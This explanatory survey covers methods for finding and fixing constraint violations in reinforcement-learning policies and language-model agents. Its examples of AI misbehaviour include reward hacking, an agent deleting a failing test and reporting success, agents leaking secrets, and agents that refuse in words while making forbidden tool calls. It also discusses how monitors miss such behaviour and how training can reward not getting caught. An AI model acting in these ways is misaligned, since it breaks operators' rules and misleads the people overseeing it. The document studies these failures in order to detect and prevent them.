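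A second check adds a successful trip and finds the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score equally. For instance, if success scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −90, driving is worthwhile as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would accept a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where this matters less.)

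The cart's operator could do the same with a violating run from the log and a compliant version of that run from the simulator. If the reward is at fault and the operator can state the missing cost, a Lagrangian algorithm can find a suitable penalty automatically. The problem is harder when the reward omits something nobody has managed to write down.

### Repairing a reward with preferences

People can often say which of two runs is better without being able to write a formula for it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such judgments to correct a reward instead of replacing it. Their method, *preference-based reward repair*, keeps the original reward r and adds a learned correction g:

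r_new(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The correction is a neural network that looks at one transition at a time. The method also needs a *reference policy*, which can be a simple one, such as an imitation of a few human demonstrations. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, using PPO.
2. Record runs from this policy and from the reference policy. Pair each run from one with each run from the other, and ask which is better.
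3. Sort the pairs by whether the original reward ranks them as the person did.
4. Fit g to all the judgments collected so far, then return to step 1 with the new reward.

The reference policy provides contrast. If both runs in a pair came from a policy that always speeds, the judgments would contain little information about speeding.

The fitting step assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the runs. Suppose the cart's speeding run scores 10.5 and the reference policy's slow run scores 10. With these scores, the formula predicts that people would prefer the slow run only 38% of the time. If people nearly always prefer it, g has to change. Lowering the speeding run's score by 2 raises that probability to 82%.

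Raising the slow run's score by 2 would fit the judgment equally well. To choose between such corrections, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms to the loss. The first keeps the correction near zero on both runs of a pair if the original reward already ranks them correctly. The second keeps it near zero on the preferred run if the original reward ranks the pair wrongly. The correction therefore mostly lowers the reward for transitions that occur in rejected runs and not in preferred ones. Both terms weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so that the correction can raise the reward if the original was too low somewhere.

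The choice of reference policy matters more for a constraint than for general performance. Suppose a cart must pass people at no more than 1 metre per second, and the reference cart passes them at 1.5 and the retrained cart at 1.2. People prefer the retrained cart every time, so the comparisons give no reason to lower its reward, although it is still too fast. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions that include noiseless judgments, once retraining stops changing the policy, the policy is at least as good as the reference. They also construct a small example in which retraining stops at such a policy, short of the best one. An operator with a stated constraint should therefore use a reference policy that meets it.

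### Results for traffic, glucose and pandemic control

The main tests used three realistic simulators and a small grid world, each with a reward known to produce bad behaviour.

| Simulator | Fault in the reward | What the policy learns | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Self-driving cars block the slip road so that motorway traffic stays fast | 361 |
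| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low | 6,241 |

No people took part. A program generated each judgment from the true reward, with some random errors. The numbers are large because the method compares every run from one policy with every run from the other, and 19 runs from each already give 361 pairs. A person with consistent opinions could sort those 38 runs with about 150 comparisons, so the human effort might be smaller than the table suggests. It might also be larger per comparison, since a full insulin run has 5,760 steps. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared thirds of these runs to save memory.)

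They compared the method with five others. One trained on the faulty reward but penalised departures from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch from preferences, one with that penalty and one without. The last two learned a correction to the faulty reward, as the method does, but without the two extra terms in the loss. One of these used the penalty and the other didn't.

After two rounds, preference-based repair was well ahead of all five other methods in insulin dosing (about 3,000 comparisons) and pandemic control (about 12,500). In traffic, it was level with learning a reward from scratch after 722 comparisons. Over nine repetitions, no other method was significantly better in any simulator once the comparisons had begun. The repaired policies also outperformed their reference policies, and a reference policy with random parameters worked about as well as the usual one.

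The method needs a reward that is at least partly right. In the grid world, it failed to repair a random reward. It also did worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the judgments noisier, so that a pair that had a 90% chance of a correct label now had a 75% chance.

The repaired reward can still contain faults. When new policies were trained on it for longer than during the repair, results stayed the same or improved in traffic and pandemic control but eventually got worse in insulin dosing. The repair had probably corrected the faults that policies found within the usual training time, and policies trained for longer found others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training for the same number of steps as during the repair. An operator who needs longer training can collect new comparisons during it. The retrained policy then needs the same tests as after any other repair, including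 a count of violations, because these experiments measured only the true reward.

### What an influence score estimates

If a policy learned from examples, the fault may lie in some of them. Shapley values can divide a violation among action dimensions, while *influence functions* divide the responsibility among training examples. An influence score estimates how a chosen quantity Q would change if one example z counted slightly more in training. The usual formula is

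influence of z on Q = −∇Q · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the training loss on z, which determines how training on z shifts the model's parameters. H contains the second derivatives of the average loss over the whole data set and measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. ∇Q is the rate at which Q changes with the parameters. Multiplying the score by −1/n, where n is the number of examples, estimates how removing z would change Q, without retraining the model.

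For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, the speed at which the cart passes people, and learns the average of ten demonstrations. Eight demonstrations were at 0.8 metres per second and two at 2.0, so the cart drives at 1.04 and breaks its limit of 1. With squared error as the loss, the formula predicts that removing one fast demonstration would lower the speed by (2.0 − 1.04)/10 = 0.096, to 0.944. Retraining on the other nine gives 0.933. Removing a slow demonstration would raise the speed by about 0.024. The scores identify the two fast demonstrations, and the estimates are close because the model is so simple.

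### IF-CPS: influence scores for safety violations

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, adapt these scores to controllers of physical systems, where each action affects the states that follow. Their controllers imitate expert demonstrations and involve no reinforcement learning. Starting from a run that breaks a constraint, they compute three scores for each demonstration:

- *Safety influence* uses the total excess over the limits as Q. It replaces the excess x at each step with log(1 + e^βx)/β, which is close to zero well inside the limit and close to x well outside it. The smoothing gives near-violations some weight too.
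- *Trajectory influence* uses the imitation error along the run, weighted by 0.99ᵗ at step t, so early mistakes count more.
- *Propagated influence* multiplies those weights by how much a small disturbance at the start of the run would have grown by step t. This requires a model of the system's dynamics.

The combined score rescales each of the three to between 0 and 1 and takes the average.

In Li and colleagues' formula for safety influence, each action affects only the next state. If the cart brakes too late, the score is therefore concentrated in moments when the cart is already braking fully. The other two scores cover the whole run, but they measure imitation error rather than violations.

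To test the method, Li and colleagues planted faulty demonstrations in a set of 100 for each of six simulated systems. They measured the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty demonstration gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect result is 1. The table gives averages over three repetitions.

| System | Standard, 10% faulty | IF-CPS, 10% faulty | Standard, 20% faulty | IF-CPS, 20% faulty |
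|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Pendulum | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Moon landing | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Drone | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Building temperature | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Across four fault rates and six systems, Li and colleagues count 18 settings in which IF-CPS did better than standard influence functions, 2 ties and 4 in which it did worse. Their printed averages are slightly more favourable, with 20 better, 3 tied and 1 worse. Standard influence functions are a weak comparison, though, because they did worse than guessing in 11 of the 24 settings. The results also vary greatly between repetitions. For the drone at both fault rates in the table, IF-CPS has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, which is possible only if two repetitions were perfect and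 the third ranked every faulty demonstration below every good one.

Li and colleagues then removed the 30 demonstrations with the highest scores from sets of 100 in which 20 were faulty. This removed all 20 faulty demonstrations for the drone, 16 for the reactor and 12 for the moon landing. Removing 30 at random would catch about 6. For the moon landing, the method also discarded 18 good demonstrations and left 8 faulty ones among the remaining 70.

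In the plotted runs after retraining, the pole stays nearly as steady as under the expert, the drone follows its figure-of-eight again, and the reactor no longer overshoots towards its temperature limit. The paper gives no violation rates for the retrained controllers, and the plots include no controller retrained after random removals. Li and colleagues only removed demonstrations. They did not test giving the blamed ones less weight, which could be a gentler option when so many of them are good.

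### Cause or correlation?

Both methods could pick out something that accompanies the violation but doesn't cause it. If the cart happens to speed only in the east corridor, a reward correction might penalise being in the corridor, and influence scores might be high for every demonstration recorded there. Engineers can test a suspected cause by changing it, retraining the policy, and checking whether the violations stop. They also need a control, such as removing the same number of randomly chosen examples.

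The experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues pass this test for the reward as a whole. They trained policies with the same algorithm on the faulty and the true reward, and only the faulty one led to the bad behaviour. Their correction is less certain to identify the right transitions. People judge whole runs, so the method has to work out which steps they disliked, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge is harder than with short segments. In addition, the extra loss terms apply to a run's total correction, so a wrong increase at one step and a wrong decrease at another can cancel out.

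In the grid world, for example, the agent has to water every tomato plant once. A reward function learned from scratch with 1,800 comparisons rewarded the agent for being on any square with a tomato, because better runs had visited more of them. The agent then stayed on one such square. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the two extra terms from their own method, the correction rewarded the squares that the reference policy happened to visit. The terms prevented that error, but the decline in insulin dosing suggests that other errors can remain. An engineer could look for them by adding comparisons that separate the possible causes, such as one between a slow run through the east corridor and a fast run elsewhere.

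Finding planted faults does not test whether IF-CPS can identify the cause of a violation. A faulty demonstration may concern states that the controller never reaches, in which case it causes no violations, and a score that correctly ignored it would lower the AUROC. Li and colleagues also report that their scores correlate with closeness to a constraint boundary (0.55 for the pendulum and 0.18 for the building), but safety influence gives more weight to steps near the boundary, so some correlation follows from its design. The retraining examples are better evidence, but they are only suggestive because they lack violation rates and a control.

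In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method more directly on a real robot arm. The robot had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually occurred in front of a white background. The policy learned to rely on the background, pulled horizontally when it should not have, and succeeded in 11 of 25 trials. A method that compared successful and failed runs attributed the failures to the book on top, which was present in them but did not cause them. The influence scores instead traced them to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers removed half of the demonstrations by score and retrained the policy, the robot succeeded in 21 of 25 trials.

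A second experiment is close to drift. A robot had learned to slide a box into place, and the researchers then moved the weight inside the box so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always failed. The researchers removed the demonstrations that the scores linked to these failures, which left a higher proportion of examples of lifting the box. After retraining, the policy succeeded between 84% and 88% of the time. As with the cart's penalty, the sliding demonstrations were sound until a change in the surroundings made them faulty.

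Scores for single examples deserve less trust. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared influence estimates with the measured effect of retraining without an example. For a small image classifier with a learning rate of 0.001, the rank correlation was 0.08, or 0.21 after they corrected the formula to account for the training algorithm. With a learning rate one hundred times smaller, the figures were 0.72 and 0.79. Li and colleagues also trained small networks at a rate of 0.001, which is a reason to check their estimates, although the result may not carry over because they used a different kind of influence estimate. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for a language model learning arithmetic, with a training set-up that makes the effects of small data changes smooth.

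Even an accurate estimate can mislead if several features occur together. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by training language models with and without the examples that teach a particular fact or grammatical pattern. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. Retraining once is not conclusive, because training twice on the same data can produce different models (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025, *Distributional Training Data Attribution*). An operator should therefore retrain several times with the blamed examples removed, and several times with random ones removed.

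In reinforcement learning, removing one training record also changes which data the policy collects next. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids this by scoring records only within a single round of training. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows the effect over several rounds, and found records in a moon-landing task that looked harmful at first but helped in the long run. Liu, Tang and colleagues also removed groups of records, retrained, and compared the measured effect with their scores. The rank correlation was 0.19 on a simulated four-legged robot and 0.22 on the half-cheetah, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler one-step method.

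Although these scores were weak, discarding the records with the worst ones reduced the number of runs needed to reach a given performance by 43% on average. But a correlation of 0.2 is too low to blame a violation on any particular run. Liu and colleagues also scored records by their effect on reward, so an operator would have to score them by their effect on violations instead and repeat the comparison with retraining.

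## Language-model agents: finding the step at which a constraint stops being followed

Influence scores are hard to apply to a large language model because its training data is enormous and often unavailable to its operators. The operators do have a record of what the model did, so they usually have to look for the fault there.

A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools such as email, databases and a command line. Software around the model, the *harness*, runs the tool calls the model writes and adds the results to the model's text. The state is all the text so far, including tool results. An action is a message or a tool call, and its dimensions are the choice of tool, the arguments and the recipient.

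Suppose the hospital uses such an agent to schedule its delivery carts, with a rule that patient data must not go to outside addresses. The agent emails a list of patients to a supplier. It is allowed to email the supplier about other things and to send the list to a ward, so neither action dimension, the recipient or the attachment, breaks the rule alone, and a monitor has to check the two together. If the reference action is emailing the cart timetable to a ward, Shapley values assign half of the violation to the recipient and half to the attachment.

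Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, check tool calls with 20 short programs that read the tool's name and arguments. For example, one kind of check looks for a missing approval number, and another looks for patient or student data in a text field. The checks flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, depending on the model.

An agent's rule is often just a sentence in its state, unlike a cart's speed limit. A model with frozen parameters can therefore stop following the rule because that sentence has disappeared.

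### Constraint drift within a single run

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "constraint drift" to mean that a safety constraint loses its force during a run, as work passes through memory, delegation and tools. This is narrower than a rise in violations after release. A constraint keeps its force if it is present when the agent acts, applies to the authority the agent is using, can be checked against the action's effects, and leaves enough evidence to reconstruct the decision later. Drift in this sense can happen in an agent's first run, so detecting it doesn't require a baseline violation rate.

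They distinguish five modes, with examples from agents that write software:

| Mode | Where the constraint weakens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | Summaries and stored notes | A ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files |
| Authority drift | Delegation to another agent | Permission to read files becomes permission to edit live settings |
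| Information-flow drift | Messages and tool inputs | A secret access key enters a message between agents |
| Accountability drift | Logs | The log records a deleted file but no evidence that the deletion was authorised |
| Utility-induced drift | Pressure to complete the task | The agent deletes a failing test and reports success |

The modes can overlap. For instance, an agent may leak a key because a summary dropped the rule against it.

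Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks among cooperating agents, to see how much a check on final answers would miss. They compared no filter, a filter on the final output only, and a filter on every recorded transfer. The table gives the share of runs that leaked private information through each channel.

| Filter | Final output | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any channel |
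|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Final output only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

When no filter was used, a monitor that read only the final output would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked. However, filtering every transfer can remove permitted information too. In another test, on held-out runs, the strictest filter let nothing forbidden through but removed all the permitted information from the final output. The best filter kept all the permitted information, with a forbidden exposure of 1.7%.

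The replay only edited old messages, so it does not show how agents would react to receiving filtered ones. It also covers only information flow and logging, not delegation or pressure to complete the task.

Li and colleagues propose to store each important rule outside the agents' text, as a signed record with a scope, a version and an expiry date. The harness would check every critical action against the current record before carrying it out. Training would compare runs on usefulness only if they passed these checks, so a good result could not make up for a violation. Li and colleagues argue that only rules that decide whether a critical action may proceed need an exact form, and that others can go to human review. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can turn an instruction like "be careful with this data" into an exact check.

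### When a summary drops the rule

Memory drift is the easiest of the five modes to measure. A long run produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the harness periodically replaces older text with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how this affects whether models follow rules. Each run began with a rule (such as a ban on purchases above $100), continued with routine work, and ended with a request that the rule forbade. The test covered nine tasks and seven models, with 189 runs in each condition.

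| Condition | Violations |
|---|---|
| Full text, including the rule | 0% |
| Summary in place of the older text | 30% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| Summary, with the rule put back afterwards | 0% |

Restoring the rule took about 47 tokens (words or parts of words). There were no violations in 189 runs, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

Further tests on one model, GLM-5.1, indicate that the missing rule was the cause. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, but never when the rule was restored to the same summary. It also complied throughout a full text of 5,900 tokens, so length was not the problem.

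The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with summaries by DeepSeek, although each figure comes from only 15 runs. Violations of organisation-specific rules, such as the spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points after summarisation. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing personal data, rose by only 6 points, because models often refuse such requests even without a rule against them. An agent could therefore pass a general safety test and still stop following its operator's rules.

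In these runs, the violation appears in the last tool call, but the rule was lost earlier, in the summary. A monitor can check each new summary for the rule and raise an alarm before the agent acts. For each of 81 runs, Chen had three models vote on whether the rule had survived. The agent violated the rule in none of the 18 runs where it had survived and in 40% of the other 63. An alarm for a missing rule would therefore have preceded every violation, but about 60% of the alarms would have come in runs with no violation. That rate is acceptable when the only response to an alarm is to put the rule back.

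### Walking back to the onset of drift

Other failures have no obvious moment like a summary. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, look for the step at which an agent leaves its task. A task may have many valid runs, for example because two look-ups can happen in either order. Let xᵢ be what the agent reads and writes at step i, and gᵢ what a valid run reads and writes there. Step d is the *drift onset* if

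- some valid run matches the agent's run at every step before d, so that xᵢ ≡ gᵢ for all i < d, and
- every valid run differs from the agent's run at some step from d onwards.

Here ≡ means "equivalent for the purposes of the task". Taken literally, both conditions hold at the first step of any failed run, so the onset has to be the latest step at which they both hold.

This definition concerns the task rather than a constraint. An agent can stay on task and still break a constraint, for example by emailing the patient list to the right supplier for the wrong reason. To find where a constraint stops being followed, an engineer could count a run as valid only if it also obeys the constraint.

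The diagnosis starts from a suspected onset, which a separate detector has to supply. A small language model then works backwards through the run:

1. It judges whether the current step serves the task.
2. If not, it lists what the step read and wrote.
3. If the step wrote anything, the model names the applications involved, so that the software can fetch their documentation.
4. It uses the documentation to sort the writes into reversible and irreversible ones.
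5. It moves back a step and repeats this until several steps in a row serve the task. Then it chooses a recovery.

If the drifted steps only read information, the method rolls the agent's message history back to before the drift began. If the cause is still present, such as a misleading document that the agent will open again, the method also warns the restarted agent. If any drifted step changed something, the method calls a human, because rolling back the history does not undo actions such as sending an email. It currently does this even when the change is reversible.

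Suppose the hospital's agent has to list late deliveries. It reads the delivery log and the ward names in steps 1 and 2, then the staff rota, holiday requests and salary records in steps 3 to 5. The detector flags step 5, and the model checks backwards from there until it finds two steps in a row that serve the task. It marks steps 5, 4 and 3 as drifted and steps 2 and 1 as on task, so the agent restarts from before step 3. If step 4 had emailed the rota to someone, the method would have called a human.

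El Hamraoui and colleagues assume that every step after the onset is off task. If the agent had returned to the delivery log for two steps in the middle of its detour, the walk would have stopped there and left the earlier part of the detour in the history.

They trained a model with about two billion parameters to perform all five roles. The model wrote four answers to each training prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the four more likely. The score combined eight checks of format and length with a larger model's judgment of the content.

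The main test used 40 tasks from AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications such as email and payments. An inserted instruction diverted the main agent, which was either GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, both now old models. The table shows task completion.

| Condition | GPT-4o, temporary cause | GPT-4o, persistent cause | GPT-4o-mini, persistent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 35.3% | 42.5% | 20.0% |
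| Drift without recovery | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery by the small trained model | 27.5% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| Recovery by the main agent's own model | 32.5% | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Recovery clearly helped, and the training was necessary, since the same small model recovered nothing in the first setting without training. The smaller differences are less certain, because GPT-4o's score without drift differs by seven points between the first two columns, as large as most of the gaps between recovery methods. GPT-4o-mini often failed to use the warning after it restarted. All the diversions in these tests involved only reading, so they provide no evidence about runs in which the agent has already changed something.

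### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent's own statements can mislead a monitor about where a constraint failed. In a small pilot reported in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six objected, but four of those six then used tools anyway. In one run, the agent said the deletion would be unethical and illegal, then read the patient database several times and finally tried to run code that would remove the record. A monitor that stopped checking after the refusal would have missed the violation. Each model attempted this task only once, and the pilot counted reading the database as acting, so the results illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

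Larger studies have since measured this gap. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of early 2026 in regulated fields such as medicine and finance. Gupta and colleagues tested five open-weight models, and Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested seven. The percentages in these studies have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable.

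| Work | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Share of written refusals in runs that also contained a forbidden tool call | From 7.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 79.3% (GPT-5.2) |
| Gupta and colleagues | Share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available | From 10% (Command R 7B) to 52% (Qwen3-14B) |
| Nawal and colleagues | Share of tool calls for harmful requests that came with a written refusal | 33.6% across all models |

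The first row comes from runs with instructions that encouraged tool use. In runs with safety instructions instead, the range was 1.0% to 31.3%. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message of each run, so an agent that looked up patient records and then declined to share them counts as having both refused and acted. Such an agent breaks a rule against accessing the records but not a rule against disclosing them.

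Cartagena and Teixeira also tried blocking the forbidden calls. This reduced leaks of personal data for every model but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted such calls. As with a shield, an operator should count blocked attempts as well as completed violations.

An agent can also have a low violation rate because it rarely calls tools. Command R 7B had the lowest rate in the second row, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. A monitor should therefore report violations per tool call as well as per request.

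To find an earlier warning, Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly each model's internal activity resembled its usual response to harmful chat requests. When this signal was weaker just before the model acted, it predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The signal is therefore more useful for detecting unsafe calls than for preventing them.

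Nawal and colleagues tested whether training a model to refuse in text also changes its tool calls. The training data paired 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers, and contained no tool calls. In three of the seven models, tool calls for new harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Of the other four, two stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one called the tool for harmless requests less often than before, at 80.7%. Each model had only one training run, and the tool could only fetch a web page.

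### Phrases that mark failing runs

*Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) uses an agent's wording to find its failures, then retrains it on text chosen to match. The failures studied are wrong answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions rather than broken constraints. But locating failures this way requires only a record of what the model wrote and a label for each run, so an operator could try it with constraint violations.

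The method first trains a model by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. It then collects short phrases from the model's reasoning and computes, for each phrase g,

a(g) = the share of runs containing g that end in a correct answer.

After rare phrases and near-duplicates are removed, the phrases with the lowest a(g) mark the failure states. For a small model on school mathematics, only 5.6% of runs containing "Let's recheck" were correct. For a stronger model on harder questions, no runs containing "the inverse of A" were correct. These phrases indicate that the model has reached a point from which it rarely recovers. They do not cause the failure, so banning them would not help.

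Ordinary reinforcement learning did little to fix these points specifically. In the small model, the share of runs that reached a failure state stayed between 5% and 7% throughout training. Yet for 46% of the affected questions, another attempt was correct, so the model was often capable of finding the answer.

For the repair, Wang and Chen collected 35 million tokens of text containing the failure phrases from the pretraining data. They trained the original model further on this text, then repeated the reinforcement learning unchanged. A control used the same amount of text, retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1". The table gives final accuracy in some of the settings. "Early" means the extra text came before the last stage of pretraining, and "late" means it came after.

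| Questions and model | No extra text | Neutral phrases | Failure phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, OLMo2-1B, early | 37.4% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| School mathematics, OLMo2-1B, late | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Mixed questions, OLMo2-1B, late | 52.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Mixed questions, Qwen3-4B, late | 72.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% |

The targeted text beat the neutral text in 10 of 11 settings. Most of the gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, roughly one point, so the consistency across settings is better evidence than any single row. In the third row, targeted text did worse than no extra text. Adding more text did not help, and accuracy in the first setting fell to 33.4% with a billion tokens.

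The effect on the failure states was mixed. In one early-insertion run on school mathematics, the share of attempts that reached a failure state rose from 5.7% to 10.6%. Over three repetitions, it rose from 6.8% to 7.6%. Attempts that reached those states succeeded more often, but the neutral text improved their success by a similar amount, so Wang and Chen do not attribute the whole gain in accuracy to the states they had diagnosed.

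In the single run, attempts with failure phrases rose from 8,859 to 16,620, and their success rate rose from 25.7% to 29.2%. The model did slightly better in these failure states but reached them much more often, so failed attempts with these phrases rose from about 6,600 to 11,800 even though its overall test accuracy improved. This increase would matter more if the failures were constraint violations.

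The repair worked better when the model lacked a specific skill. After the extra training, runs with "the inverse of A" were correct 50% of the time, while those with "Let's recheck" improved only from 5.6% to 6.3%. Text that shows how to invert a matrix contains the missing procedure, but text about rechecking can't show what went wrong in the model's current answer. There could be a similar difference between an agent that breaks a constraint because it doesn't know how to request an approval and one that knows how but goes ahead without it.

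Some violations can be detected from an agent's wording. Cartagena and Teixeira ran a keyword classifier on 254 unsafe runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 222 in which the model recognised the risk in its reasoning before going ahead. But their separate, hand-written list of ten risk phrases would have missed a run in which the model decided to leave the matter to the tools' access controls. Phrases collected from violating runs might catch such cases.

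### Violations that nobody notices

Retraining on recorded failures has a general limit. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that training can penalise only the violations someone notices, so it can't favour a policy that always complies over one that complies only where a violation would be noticed. They argue that adding hidden tests only enlarges the set of noticed cases. For rules that no gain should outweigh, they recommend software outside the model that makes the forbidden action unavailable. This is practical when the rule restricts access to a file or a tool, but much harder when it protects a secret that the agent could paraphrase in an email it is allowed to send.
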